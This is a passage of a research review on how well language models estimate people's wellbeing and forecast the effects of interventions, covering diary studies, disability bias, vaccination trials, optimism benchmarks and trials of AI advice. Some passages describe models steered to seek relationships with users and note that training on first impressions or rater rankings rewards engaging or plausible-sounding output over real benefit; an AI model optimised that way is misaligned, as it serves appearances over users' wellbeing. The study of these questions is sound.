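Participants felt well understood by the app, rating it 5.5 out of 7 on average, but their ratings barely correlated with the size of its errors in estimating pleasantness (−0.01) and arousal (0.03). Participants never saw the estimates, and judged the app by whether it asked good questions and acknowledged their feelings. Developers therefore can't use such ratings to find out which estimates are right.

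The 0.67 pools everybody's sessions, so some of it may come from distinguishing cheerful people from gloomy ones. To track how one person is doing, a model has to distinguish her good days from her bad ones. *Estimating Longitudinal Changes in Workday Happiness From Daily Report Texts Among Employees* (Hayashi, Ito and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 652 short diary entries written over six months by 11 employees of a Japanese electronics company. With each entry, they answered "Were you happy today?" from 0 to 10. A Japanese version of Llama, which had no training on such entries, estimated their answers. Calculated separately for each employee, the correlation between estimates and answers ranged from −0.05 to 0.81, and the average error ranged from 0.8 to 4.4 points. The employees were rating whole days, so their answers measure remembered utility more than experienced utility.

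The evidence on experienced utility is therefore thin. Koch and colleagues' sample is large, but they didn't test a modern assistant. The two studies that gave diary text to general-purpose language models included 30 people in total, and participants in only one of them reported how they felt at the time. The evidence shows that people's words carry information about their momentary feelings, but not how accurately current models would estimate those feelings for most users.

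Results from short diary entries may also overstate how well the method works. *Language measures correlate with other measures used to study emotion* found that people's language matched their reported emotions in a two-minute monologue but not in a half-hour conversation. The paper suggests that people may report their feelings during a long conversation based on its peak and its end, as the colonoscopy patients did with pain, or that natural speech may reveal less about emotion than answers to a prompt.

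The tone of people's writing can also improve more than their mood does. *GenAI-DBT* (2026), a small randomised trial, compared a general chatbot with one that taught mindfulness skills from dialectical behaviour therapy. Participants' writing became more positive with the mindfulness chatbot than with the general one, but the difference in reported mood was not statistically significant. An objective that rewarded positive writing would still have favoured the mindfulness chatbot.

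### One person or a thousand

The usefulness of a correlation of 0.5 or 0.8 depends on whether the estimate is for an individual or a group. If the estimates are well calibrated, the typical error for one person is

$$\text{SD(answers)} \times \sqrt{1-r^2}$$

The table uses the standard deviation of life satisfaction in the World Values Survey, 2.28 points, and assumes bell curves. The last column shows how many of the people a model places in the least satisfied tenth are really in it.

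| Correlation | Typical error (points) | Pairs in the right order (%) | Correctly placed in lowest tenth (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3 | 50 | 10 |
| 0.33 | 2.2 | 61 | 23 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 67 | 32 |
| 0.8 | 1.4 | 80 | 56 |

With a correlation of 0.5, an estimate of 6 has a 95% range of about 2 to 10, which is nearly useless for advising one person. At 0.8, the range is still about 3 to 9. If a system then offered help to everyone it placed in the lowest tenth, 44% of them would not belong there, though many of those would be only slightly above the cut-off.

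Averages are much more accurate than individual estimates, because random errors cancel out. For a group of 1,000 people, the typical error of the average is 0.06 points with a correlation of 0.5 and 0.04 with a correlation of 0.8, provided the model isn't biased for that group. A model with either correlation would be accurate enough for a city that wanted to know whether its residents had become happier.

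Averaging over more people doesn't remove bias. Llama 3.3 underestimated the Scottish speakers by 13.6 points on average, and recording a thousand more of them would measure that error more precisely without reducing it. If the bias differs between groups, more data will make a wrong comparison between them look more certain.

### How models portray disabled people

Disability is an important test case for this kind of bias, because outsiders often misjudge how disabled people experience their lives. In *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles*, Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher (2026) had GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mixtral write 1,080 social media posts in the voice of someone with a disability, such as blindness, cerebral palsy or depression. They compared these with about 1,250 Reddit posts by people who said they had such conditions.

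A word-based program classified between 96% and 99.7% of each model's posts as positive, but 53% of the real posts as negative. Another program found signs of moderate or severe depression in almost half of the real posts but in none of GPT-4o mini's, even when the model was playing someone with depression. Words such as "grateful", "journey" and "community" distinguished the models' posts, while real people wrote more about pain, doctors, jobs and money.

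The comparison exaggerates the difference. One of the six forums was for people with depression, and people often go to such forums when they need help. The prompts told the models to introduce themselves, which calls for a more cheerful tone. The programs that scored the posts also only inferred feelings from the text, and someone who posts angrily about losing her benefits may still rate her life at 7. The Reddit posts do show that the models leave out troubles that many disabled people write about, but they can't show that disabled people are unhappy.

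People asked to imagine illness or disability usually make the opposite mistake and overestimate the unhappiness it causes. Models may do the same when they fill in a questionnaire. Bombieri and colleagues cite a study in which models answering as disabled people reported lower life satisfaction, education and income. Disability had a lasting effect in the German panel, so the models may be right that satisfaction is lower, and the error would be in how much lower. The same model could therefore overstate a disabled person's wellbeing when it writes about their life and understate it when it answers a questionnaire.

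Neither experiment gave a model a disabled person's own words and compared its estimate with that person's own rating. Researchers could do this with the same diary methods if they recruited enough disabled participants to calculate the model's average error for them separately.

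## Predicting what an intervention will change

To help a user, an assistant has to estimate how much each possible action would change her wellbeing. It would need these estimates even if it could tell from her messages exactly how satisfied she is now.

Suppose a city runs a weekly lunch club for lonely people and assigns places by lottery. A year later, life satisfaction averages 6.3 among people who got a place and 6.0 among those who didn't. Two models estimated both averages in advance.

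| | With a place | Without a place | Average error | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real result | 6.3 | 6.0 | | +0.3 |
| Model A | 6.1 | 6.2 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Model B | 5.0 | 4.7 | 1.3 | +0.3 |

Model A is very accurate about levels, but a system that relied on it would close the club. Model B makes everyone look miserable and gets the effect exactly right. If $e_1$ is the error in the estimate with a place and $e_0$ the error without one, then

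$$\text{estimated effect} - \text{true effect} = e_1 - e_0$$

Errors that are the same with and without the intervention cancel out, however large they are. But because most effects on life satisfaction are small, even a small difference between the errors can reverse the sign of the estimated effect. The experiment that changed only the income in survey profiles produced estimated effects, but nobody can tell how accurate they were without a trial to compare them with.

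### Forecasts of survey experiments

The most encouraging evidence comes from survey experiments, in which researchers randomly assign people to read different texts and compare their answers to the same questions. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 of these experiments, all on nationally representative samples of Americans. They had GPT-4 simulate how people would answer after reading each text, and took the difference between the simulated groups' answers as the predicted effect. Across 476 effects, the predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real results and were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters.

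The final version of the study, published in *Nature* in 2026, covers 469 effects and about 119,000 participants. The correlation stayed high for experiments that weren't public when GPT-4's training data ended, so memorised results can't explain it.

GPT-4 was much better at ranking the effects than at judging their size. Bickley, an economist who wrote a commentary on the *Nature* paper, notes that the predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. If a model always doubles effects, a developer can halve its predictions. But a system that doesn't correct for the exaggeration will make bad trades. It would estimate the lunch club's gain of 0.3 points as 0.6, and accept a loss of 0.4 to somebody else in return.

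The 0.85 correlation may also overstate how well GPT-4 would choose between options. It pools effects from experiments on many topics, and some of the accuracy could come from predicting which topics people change their minds about. An agent usually has to compare several ways of achieving the same goal. Megastudies, which are large experiments that test many interventions against the same outcome, are closer to that task. In a second collection of 15 megastudies with 606 effects, the correlations were lower, though still comparable to those of expert forecasters.

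Models have had some success outside surveys too. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) built an automated system that correctly predicted 78% of the conclusions from 276 field experiments, which test how people behave in everyday settings. Such predictions are useful for deciding which interventions to try first. But a system can correctly predict that an intervention works without predicting whether its effect is large enough to justify the cost.

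### Realistic answers and wrong effects

Developers often have no trial to compare a model with, so they check whether its simulated answers look like real people's answers, a property called statistical realism. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) tested whether this check is a good substitute for comparison with a trial.

The data came from an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries saw either one of 11 interventions about climate change or none. One intervention told people how many scientists agree about climate change, and another had them write a letter to future generations. The researchers measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and how many trees people earned by doing a tedious task. Three small models, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, received each participant's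 profile and the text of any intervention they saw, and estimated their answers.

The models predicted people's answers almost as accurately as regressions trained on real answers. On a scale from 0 to 100, the models' average error was 24 to 26 points, and the regressions' was 23 to 24. But when predicting the effects of the interventions, the models were off by about 9 points, compared with only 4 for the regressions.

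The true gap between the models and the regressions is probably wider. Each intervention had only about 80 participants per country, so the measured effects contain a lot of random error. A rough calculation puts this random error at around 4 points on average, which could account for most of the regressions' error but less than half of the models' error.

Choosing the prompt that gave the most realistic answers made predictions of an intervention's effects less accurate. Li and Ji compared prompts using only people who had seen no intervention, as a developer without a trial would have to. The prompt that showed the model the real answers of six similar people gave the most realistic answers for all three models, but it increased the error in predicted effects in eight of nine comparisons. Claude's error for the effect of tree planting rose from 8 points to 44.

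Another prompt had the model reason from a person's values to their beliefs and then to their behaviour. This reduced the error in predicted effects in eight of nine comparisons, to between 5.4 and 5.8 points overall, but didn't consistently make the answers more realistic. Prompting could therefore improve the predictions considerably, but a developer would have needed data on real effects to find out which prompts helped.

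The models did worst on tree planting, the only outcome that required people to do something. People's belief in climate change barely predicted how many trees they earned, with a correlation of 0.11. The correlation was 0.39 in GPT-4o mini's simulated answers and 0.75 with the reasoning prompt. Li and Ji think the models partly inferred behaviour from attitudes. This can't be the main source of error, because the reasoning prompt produced the strongest correlation and still gave the most accurate effect estimates. Relying on attitudes would still be a problem in a model that advises on wellbeing, since people can like a programme that does nothing for them.

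### Two vaccination trials

Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, tested models on officially recorded behaviour from two trials of interventions to increase Covid vaccination, one in Sweden and one in rural Ghana. GPT-4o and four open models estimated each participant's probability of vaccination from a description of the person and the treatment they had received.

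The open models' estimates of vaccination rates were wrong by up to 75 percentage points. As Model B showed, a model could in principle get the levels that wrong and still get the effects right, but these models got the effects wrong too. The table shows the effects of the five Swedish treatments, in percentage points, with the models as their developers released them. Only the 200-kronor payment had an effect clearly different from zero.

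| Treatment | Real effect | OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 32B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 32B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | 4.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 5.7 | 8.4 | 4.2 |
| Social impact | 0.1 | 0.0 | 9.4 | 0.4 | 33.8 | 5.7 |
| Arguments | 0.5 | 1.1 | 36.3 | 43.1 | 23.6 | 2.4 |
| Information | 0.8 | −0.1 | 27.3 | −0.4 | 37.8 | 1.7 |
| No reminders | −2.1 | 0.0 | −28.1 | −2.9 | −3.5 | 0.3 |

None of the five models ranked the payment first. A system that picked the treatment with the highest estimate would have chosen one that did almost nothing. For three of the models, the estimated gain from the chosen treatment was more than 35 points.

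In Ghana, a small cash payment raised vaccination by 13 points. OLMo 2 32B predicted that it would lower vaccination by 39 points, and GPT-4o predicted a fall of 5.5. Qwen3 32B came within about 2 points of the real effect, but its training data may have included the published results.

Training the four open models on other vaccination studies didn't fix the problem. After this training, they estimated the effect of the Swedish payment at 45, 20, 8 and −5 points.

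Batistoni and colleagues then trained the models on pilot data from a fifth of the trial's participants. Most of the estimated vaccination rates now fell within the range that chance would produce. In Sweden, the models' typical error in estimating treatment effects dropped to between 2.3 and 3.0 points, but this was no better than forecasting that no treatment had any effect, which was off by 2.3 points. The models had mostly copied the pilot results, including their random errors. They estimated the effect of the payment at 1.6 to 2.8 points.

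Training a model to predict individual outcomes gives it very little information about treatment effects. Batistoni and colleagues calculate that an effect of 5 percentage points changes the average squared error of the predictions by only about 0.002. A model can therefore get almost the best possible score while ignoring the treatment. The same would happen if a developer trained a model to match people's life satisfaction and hoped the model would learn what improves it.

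These results are probably weaker than GPT-4's correlation of 0.85, even though GPT-4 is older than any of these models, because the tasks differ. The survey experiments measured how a text changed people's answers to a question a few minutes later, and language models are trained on many examples of how people respond to text. In the vaccination trials, the outcome was whether people went and got the injection. Stronger models might narrow the gap, since most of the models that did badly were small.

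### What a test on wellbeing would need

Most of these outcomes, such as belief in climate change, trees earned and vaccinations, are not measures of how well someone's life is going. An intervention meant to improve people's lives combines features of both kinds of study. Its outcome is often a survey answer, but that answer results from months of having more money or feeling less depressed.

Trials of cash transfers and psychotherapy in low- and middle-income countries would make good targets for prediction. The Happier Lives Institute has gathered many that measured happiness or life satisfaction, and has compared the effects on these measures with the effects on symptoms of depression and anxiety. Psychotherapy's effect on wellbeing was 0.07 standard deviations larger than its effect on symptoms, and 1.18 times as large, which implies effects of about 0.46 on wellbeing and 0.39 on symptoms.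 The same calculation for cash transfers gives an effect on wellbeing of about 0.1.

If life satisfaction varied as much as it does in the World Values Survey, psychotherapy would raise it by about one point and cash by about 0.2 points. To test a model fairly, researchers would describe a trial to it before the results were public and ask it to estimate the average outcome in each group. They would then score the difference between the two estimates against the actual result, and do the same for a forecast of no effect and for the average effect in earlier trials. The last comparison matters because a model could do well just by remembering that psychotherapy usually helps.

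Trial size also matters. With 1,000 people in each group, chance can shift a measured effect by about 0.09 standard deviations in either direction. Researchers could barely distinguish a perfect forecast from a forecast of no effect with a cash transfer trial of that size, so they would have to combine many trials. For psychotherapy, 100 people per group would be enough to rule out a forecast of no effect, because the effect is more than four times as large as that of cash transfers.

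Comparing the two interventions would also show whether a model overestimates, as people tend to, how much lasting happiness material goods bring. If it did, it would predict an effect of cash too close to that of psychotherapy.

### Are models too optimistic?

Estimating an intervention's effect often involves estimating the chance that a plan will work. Liu and Kirshner (2024), in *The Futures Too Bright*, found that GPT-4 was too optimistic when it forecast outcomes for individual people. This bias shrank when they framed the same task and data as about something other than a person. The bias came at least partly from GPT-4's tendency to build a positive story out of descriptive information.

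Optimism that applies equally to every option cancels out when the options are compared. But people usually have more to say about the option they are considering than about carrying on as before. If the woman with the job offer writes three hopeful paragraphs about the new city and one line about her life now, a model with GPT-4's bias will probably overestimate what she would gain by moving.

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, looked for optimism in 16 newer models. They wrote 60 scenarios without a known answer, such as whether a student will pass an exam, and asked each model for the probability of success and, separately, for the probability of failure. The two should add up to 100%. Their score is

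$$\text{skew} = P(\text{success}) - \big(100 - P(\text{failure})\big)$$

and they interpret a positive score as optimism. Fourteen models had positive scores, from 4.2 to 16.6. Only Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had negative ones, at −5.1 and −7.7.

Cho and Koshiyama also compared models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. That training raised the score in all four Llama models they tested, by 15 to 41 points, and lowered it in all five Qwen models, by 6 to 16 points. They conclude that this training determines whether a model is optimistic or pessimistic.

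The score doesn't support that conclusion, because it stays the same if the probabilities of success and failure are swapped. It measures only whether the two add up to more or less than 100%. A model that gives a start-up a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure scores −15, which would count as pessimism.

On average, GPT-5.4 mini gave about 57% for success and 56% for failure, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave about 43% and 49%. Their scores are 21 points apart. But if each pair is rescaled to add up to 100%, the chance of success is about 51% for GPT-5.4 mini and 47% for Claude, a difference of 4 points. Cho and Koshiyama attribute GPT-5.4 mini's score to the model inflating both probabilities. Testing whether either model is too optimistic would require scenarios with known outcomes.

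Some of their other results are more useful for judging forecasts of effects. In one test, they strengthened or weakened the evidence for an outcome in steps, so the model's probability should have kept moving in one direction. For five models, including Claude Opus 4.6, it moved the wrong way in 27% to 47% of cases. A system that compares a person's prospects before and after a small improvement needs its estimates to move in the right direction.

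Changing a single sentence of background also had a large effect on the estimates. Replacing an unfavourable sentence with a favourable one, such as that a company's founder has ten years of experience, raised GPT-5.4's estimates by about 20 points and Claude Sonnet's by about 26. Some increase is reasonable, since experience helps, but nobody knows how much of this one was justified. When a scenario stated the real success rate, every model gave that rate as its estimate. Developers should therefore give a model measured rates and effects whenever they have them, instead of asking it to estimate them.

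### Correcting predictions with real outcomes

Even badly biased predictions can be useful to researchers who also have real outcomes. Suppose 200 people apply to the lunch club and a lottery gives half of them a place. A model reads all 200 applications and predicts how satisfied each person would be with a place. Its predictions average 8.2 for the people who got a place, 8.0 for those who didn't, and 8.1 overall.

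The members really average 6.3, so the model is far too optimistic. But the difference between 8.2 and 8.0 suggests that the lottery happened to favour people who would have been slightly more satisfied anyway. The researchers can correct for that. If people whose predictions differ by one point differ in reality by half a point on average, the corrected estimate of how satisfied all 200 would be with a place is

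$$6.3 - 0.5 \times (8.2 - 8.1) = 6.25$$

If every prediction were three points lower, the difference in brackets would still be 0.1 and the answer would still be 6.25, so the model's general tendency to predict too high doesn't affect the result.

Ruan, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Boost the Power of Randomized Experiments Without Statistical Bias?*, turned this idea into a full method called CALM. It works as follows:

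1. Split the participants at random into three parts.
2. Take a few treated people from the first part and show the model their details and real outcomes as examples. Have it predict how everyone in the other two parts would do with the treatment. Repeat this with different examples and average the predictions, because any one set of examples can distort them.
3. Use the second part to estimate the average real outcome and the average prediction for people with the same recorded traits, such as age and employment. Also estimate the weight $\omega$, which shows how far real outcomes follow the predictions among such people.
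4. In the third part, calculate the usual estimate from the trial and correct it for chance differences in the predictions, as in the lunch club example.
5. Swap the roles of the three parts until each has played every role, and combine the results. Do the same for the condition without treatment, and subtract to get the effect.

The weight in step 3 is

$$\omega = \frac{\text{Cov}(Y, Y^{\dagger})}{\text{Var}(Y^{\dagger})}$$

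where $Y$ is the real outcome and $Y^{\dagger}$ the prediction. If the predictions are noise, $\omega$ is close to zero and the researchers are left with the ordinary result of the trial. Ruan and colleagues prove that in large samples the method stays accurate even if the predictions are biased, and that it becomes more precise whenever they carry information that the recorded traits don't.

CALM was applied to an American trial, with 2,193 participants, of smartphone apps for people with symptoms of depression. The outcome was the PHQ-9, a questionnaire about symptoms such as low mood and poor appetite, which is much closer to wellbeing than vaccination is. The model could use participants' own explanations of why they had joined. CALM gave narrower margins of error than standard methods and detected an effect among Hispanic women that those methods had missed. This effect needs confirmation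 in another trial, because results for small subgroups are often due to chance.

The gains can be modest. Batistoni and colleagues used a related method on the Swedish vaccination trial and found that the gain depended on $\rho$, the correlation between predictions and outcomes after accounting for what the trial's own analysis already used:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{1}{1 - 0.75\,\rho^2}$$

The 0.75 comes from how the participants were divided up. Predictions that have a correlation of 0.2 with outcomes improve precision as much as adding 3% more participants, and a correlation of 0.4 is equivalent to adding 14%. The best model's predictions were equivalent to adding 15%, or about 250 people. GPT-4o's gain was 6% to 11%, although its estimates of the vaccination rates were off by 10 to 16 percentage points. A simple regression on four questions about attitudes to vaccines did about as well as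 the best model, so researchers should try a regression first.

Whether predictions are worth using also depends on how much they cost compared with recruiting more people. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) shows when several methods of this kind improve precision, and provides software that helps researchers divide a budget between predictions and recruitment.

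All of these methods need data from people who have already received the intervention and reported how they are doing. A city could use the methods to learn more from its lunch club lottery, but they can't correct a model's advice to the woman with the job offer in the same way, because nobody has randomly assigned people like her to move or stay.

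## AI advice and wellbeing weeks later

Researchers can randomly assign people to get advice from a model and ask them weeks later how they are doing, though they can't randomly assign the woman to move. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports such a trial from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI.

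### Twenty minutes with GPT-4o

In July 2025, 2,302 British adults filled in questionnaires about their wellbeing and chose to answer questions about their health, career or relationships, such as whether they often felt lonely or were overdue for promotion. Each was then randomly assigned to one of nine kinds of 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. In eight, the model helped with a personal problem, and its instructions varied in whether they stressed safety, whether they asked for specific, actionable advice, and whether they included the person's demographic details and questionnaire answers. In the ninth, the control condition, people talked about a hobby or interest. Everyone repeated the questionnaires straight afterwards, and about 95% did so again two to three weeks later.

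By then, 75.6% of people in the advice conditions said they had followed the model's advice. In the control group, 59.5% said the same, because GPT-4o kept making suggestions even when the subject was hobbies. Giving the model personal information raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. People didn't seem to be more cautious when more was at stake, and 62% of those who rated their problem as very severe still followed the advice. All these figures are self-reported, and some people may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear.

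Luettgau and colleagues measured wellbeing by combining answers to 90 questions, on topics such as mood, anxiety, physical symptoms, work and social life, into a single score. One unit is roughly the standard deviation among participants. The table compares how much different groups' scores changed from before the conversation.

| Comparison | Straight after | Two to three weeks later |
|---|---|---|
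| Advice minus hobbies | −0.09 | −0.02 |
| Personalised advice minus hobbies | −0.07 | 0.00 |
| Advice conditions: followed advice minus didn't | +0.05 | +0.11 |
| Hobby condition: followed advice minus didn't | +0.13 | +0.17 |

People who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse immediately afterwards than people who had discussed a hobby. Much of this gap seems to exist because talking about hobbies made people feel better, though the paper's summary calls it a reduction in wellbeing. By the follow-up, the gap had closed and both groups' wellbeing was roughly back to where it had started.

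At follow-up, people given personalised advice were 0.05 units better off than people given advice without personal information, but no better off than the hobby group. People who followed the advice improved more than those who didn't, but the same was true of people who followed suggestions about their hobbies. Perhaps acting on any suggestion improves wellbeing. It seems at least as likely that people who were ready to change something in their lives both followed the advice and felt better for other reasons.

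### The smallest effect the trial could detect

Luettgau and colleagues did no formal power analysis, but the width of their interval shows what they could have found. The 95% interval for the difference at follow-up runs from −0.07 to 0.04. Such an interval spans about 3.9 standard errors, so the standard error is 0.11 / 3.9, or about 0.028. A trial has an 80% chance of detecting an effect that is 2.8 standard errors from zero, which here is

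$$2.8 \times 0.028 \approx 0.08$$

The sample sizes give a similar answer. People's scores at different times correlated at 0.89 or more, so the standard deviation of the changes was at most $\sqrt{2(1-0.89)}$, or 0.47. With about 1,950 people in the advice conditions and 240 in the control group at follow-up, the standard error would be at most

$$0.47 \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{1950}+\frac{1}{240}} \approx 0.032$$

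If life satisfaction rose in step with the combined score, and varied as much as it does in the World Values Survey, an effect of 0.08 standard deviations would be about 0.18 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The Happier Lives Institute estimates that cash transfers have an effect of about 0.1 standard deviations and psychotherapy about 0.46. The trial would therefore probably have detected an advantage over hobby talk as large as the effect of a cash transfer, and almost certainly one as large as the effect of psychotherapy.

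The study could easily have missed a smaller but worthwhile advantage. The top of the interval, 0.04, equals about 0.09 points of life satisfaction. That is tiny for one person, but it would be well worth 20 minutes if it lasted a year. A few people could also have gained a lot without changing the average much. If one person in twenty made a decision that raised their wellbeing by half a standard deviation, and nobody else gained anything, the average would rise by only 0.025 standard deviations.

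The design made small effects harder to find because only one participant in nine was in the control group. Splitting the same number of people evenly between advice and hobbies would have lowered the smallest detectable effect to about 0.05.

### Advice that raters like

GPT-4o's advice does well when people judge it by reading it. For *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026) took 50 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for help with self-discipline. For each post, they collected the comment with the most votes, another highly rated comment, and replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5. Then 161 people who worked in jobs such as teaching, human resources, counselling and personal training rated and ranked the replies without being told who had written them. The researchers call these raters experts but acknowledge that they may not technically be.

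Both models ranked clearly above even the top-voted comments. Their lead was larger when raters ranked the replies by how much they would benefit the person in the long run. GPT-4o scored slightly higher than the newer GPT-5 on nearly every quality.

Some of the lead may come from length. For the 25 posts used in a second experiment, GPT-4o's replies averaged 191 words and the top comments 113. Kumar and colleagues then had a model edit the human comments. One version averaged 317 words, and new raters ranked it best overall. Another incorporated the first raters' suggestions but stayed at about 120 words, and they ranked it last. The edits differed in more than length, so this only suggests that length matters, but a longer reply can easily look more thorough without being more useful.

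These results don't contradict the trial. GPT-4o's advice could be better than a stranger's and still do no more for wellbeing than a chat about gardening. When judging long-term benefit, raters also had to imagine that the person follows the advice consistently for months, which people often fail to do. The raters were predicting how somebody else's life would go and could have been wrong, and nobody followed up with the people who had written the posts to find out how they were doing.

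Training a model on such rankings would reward it for advice that sounds beneficial to outsiders. The trial suggests that a model can be good at giving such advice, and persuade three quarters of people to act on it, without measurably changing how they feel a few weeks later.

### Five days of personalised advice

Real assistants increasingly remember their users, so a single conversation with a model that knows nothing about the user may not be a fair test. In September 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind published *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a longer study of personalisation. In it, 992 people each had five daily conversations of 15 to 20 minutes about relationship topics such as setting boundaries. One group's model started afresh every day, a second group's received summaries of the earlier conversations, and a third group's received a profile based on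 a long questionnaire.

The study didn't measure wellbeing. Its closest measure was self-efficacy, people's confidence that they can solve their own problems, and personalisation had no detectable effect on it. The study didn't measure trust directly either, but people in all three groups rated the model as slightly more competent and useful each day, and felt closer to it. Personalisation didn't speed up these changes.

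To test reliance, the researchers asked people to list uses for a paperclip and offered them suggestions from an assistant, some of them physically impossible. People who had talked to a personalised model accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than the group without personalisation. In an exploratory analysis, however, the group whose model remembered earlier conversations accepted an average of about 0.5 more plausible suggestions than the group without personalisation.

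Personalisation initially made people less willing to act on the advice. After the first session, their agreement that they would follow it was 0.34 points lower on a 7-point scale in the memory group and 0.39 points lower in the questionnaire group. By the fifth day, the questionnaire group's gap had shrunk by about half. The memory group's model had nothing to remember on the first day, so the most likely cause is that both models were instructed to personalise their replies. In the British trial, personal information made people more likely to follow advice. The results may differ because that trial measured what people reported having done weeks later, while this study measured same-day intentions.

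The most worrying result is that, after five days, participants were more comfortable asking the chatbot for advice than asking a friend or even a specialist such as a therapist. Comfort with human advisers fell in the group without personalisation and in the memory group, but held steady for friends and specialists in the questionnaire group. Akbulut and colleagues had no group that skipped the conversations, so they can't be sure the conversations caused the fall.

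If people replaced friends with a chatbot, their wellbeing could suffer in ways that a short study would miss. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of the companion service Character.AI twice, about a year apart, and found that sustained companionship use predicted less contact with people, which in turn predicted lower wellbeing. This is weak evidence of causation, because people may turn to a chatbot when their friendships are already fading. Only 439 of the 1,182 participants answered the second survey, although the researchers tried to correct for the losses.

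### Why wellbeing didn't improve

One conversation may be too little to affect wellbeing. The same institute tested longer exposure in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to a version of Meta's Llama for five to ten minutes every weekday. Researchers randomly assigned them to discuss either personal and emotional topics or British politics. At the end, emotional health was 0.06 standard deviations worse in the group that discussed personal and emotional topics than in the politics group. Whether the model could remember earlier conversations made no detectable difference.

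This makes it less likely that more conversation would have produced a large benefit, but doesn't rule it out. The daily conversations offered emotional support more than practical advice, and the model was smaller than the leading ones. Several researchers worked on both trials. In a non-random comparison with people who had only one conversation, those who discussed emotional topics for a month were about equally well off, and those who discussed politics were slightly better off. Kirk and colleagues therefore think emotional conversations did no direct harm but took up time that people could have spent better.

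The month of data also shows that people's immediate reactions can be misleading. The researchers had adjusted some copies of the model to be warm and seek a relationship with the user, and others to avoid one. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Conversations with these models also improved people's mood slightly, but this benefit shrank over the month, and there was no detectable effect on emotional or social health. People were sadder when conversations with these models ended, and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Training on first impressions would therefore favour a model that people like less over time and that has no detectable lasting benefit for them.

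Talking about hobbies may also have helped, which would hide a benefit from advice. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, compared a chatbot with nothing. They gave some of 486 American students an app called Flourish, which combines a chatbot with exercises such as going for a mindful walk or complimenting someone, and put the rest on a waiting list. After six weeks, the app's users reported more positive feelings, by 0.33 standard deviations, but the researchers detected no effect on negative feelings, depression or anxiety. Because the comparison group was only waiting, some of the gain could come from users expecting the app to help. Two of the six authors work for the company that makes Flourish, and a third holds shares in it.

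Everyone in the advice trial had a conversation, so the trial can't rule out that both kinds of conversation helped. But wellbeing in both groups returned to roughly its starting level, so the conversations had a lasting benefit only if wellbeing would otherwise have fallen during those weeks. That could happen to someone in a crisis, but it is unlikely for the average of a representative sample in July.

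Insensitive questionnaires are a poor explanation for the overall result, because the same score detected differences of 0.09 straight after the conversation and 0.05 between personalised and other advice at follow-up. The score may still have missed narrow improvements, because it captured only 27% of the variation in the 90 questions. Advice that improved only someone's relationship with their manager, for example, would barely have changed it.

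Timing is a more serious problem. Someone who takes a model's advice to look for another job will probably not have had an interview within three weeks. If the woman had moved because a model advised it, at the follow-up she would still have been unpacking, missing her friends and waiting for her first pay cheque. Advice about big decisions could turn out well only later, or look good early and turn out badly. In her case, a follow-up after a year would be much more informative than one after three weeks.

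Whether people sought the advice also matters. Participants in the British trial could choose the topic, but they were paid to have the conversation and may not have wanted help. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), a 28-day trial of daily conversations with ChatGPT, reached the conclusion stated in its title. People who go to an assistant with a pressing question might gain more than the British participants did.

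The remaining possibility is that the advice doesn't serve wellbeing. The data are consistent with this, but equally consistent with the advice being sensible and the problems minor, as Luettgau and colleagues say they were in most of the conversations. The data rule out a large average benefit or harm within three weeks, compared with casual conversation. They don't show whether good advice on a major decision improves a person's life.

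### Adding a forecast to the trial

None of these studies asked a model to forecast the participants' wellbeing. If asked, GPT-4o might have correctly predicted that people would feel about the same three weeks later. The trial therefore tests whether a model's advice helps, but not whether a model can predict which advice will help. A welfare-based system would need to make such predictions to choose between pieces of advice.

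Researchers could test both in one trial:

1. Before the conversation, give the model the person's questionnaire answers and a description of the problem. Have it write two sensible suggestions, labelled A and B at random, and forecast the person's wellbeing after three weeks and after a year if she gets each one.
2. Ask the participant to make the same forecasts, and store both sets before anything else happens.
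3. Choose one suggestion at random and have the model discuss only that one. Assign some people to no conversation at all.
4. Measure wellbeing at both dates.

Scoring the forecasts by how well they match people's later wellbeing would be far too easy. Scores in the British trial were so stable that a model could reach a correlation of about 0.89 by copying each person's first score. The forecasts need to predict which suggestion works better, and by how much. Let $g_i$ be the forecast for person $i$ with suggestion A minus the forecast with suggestion B, and let $D_i$ be 1 if she got A and 0 if she got B. The researchers would then fit

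$$\Delta Y_i = a + c\,g_i + D_i\,(b + d\,g_i) + e_i$$

where $\Delta Y_i$ is the change in her wellbeing and $e_i$ is what the equation leaves unexplained. With well-calibrated forecasts, $b$ is about 0 and $d$ about 1, so people for whom the model forecasts an extra 0.2 from suggestion A really do gain 0.2 more from it on average. If $d$ is 0, the forecasts are useless for choosing between the suggestions. A value of 0.5 would mean that the model doubles the differences, as GPT-4 did with survey experiments.

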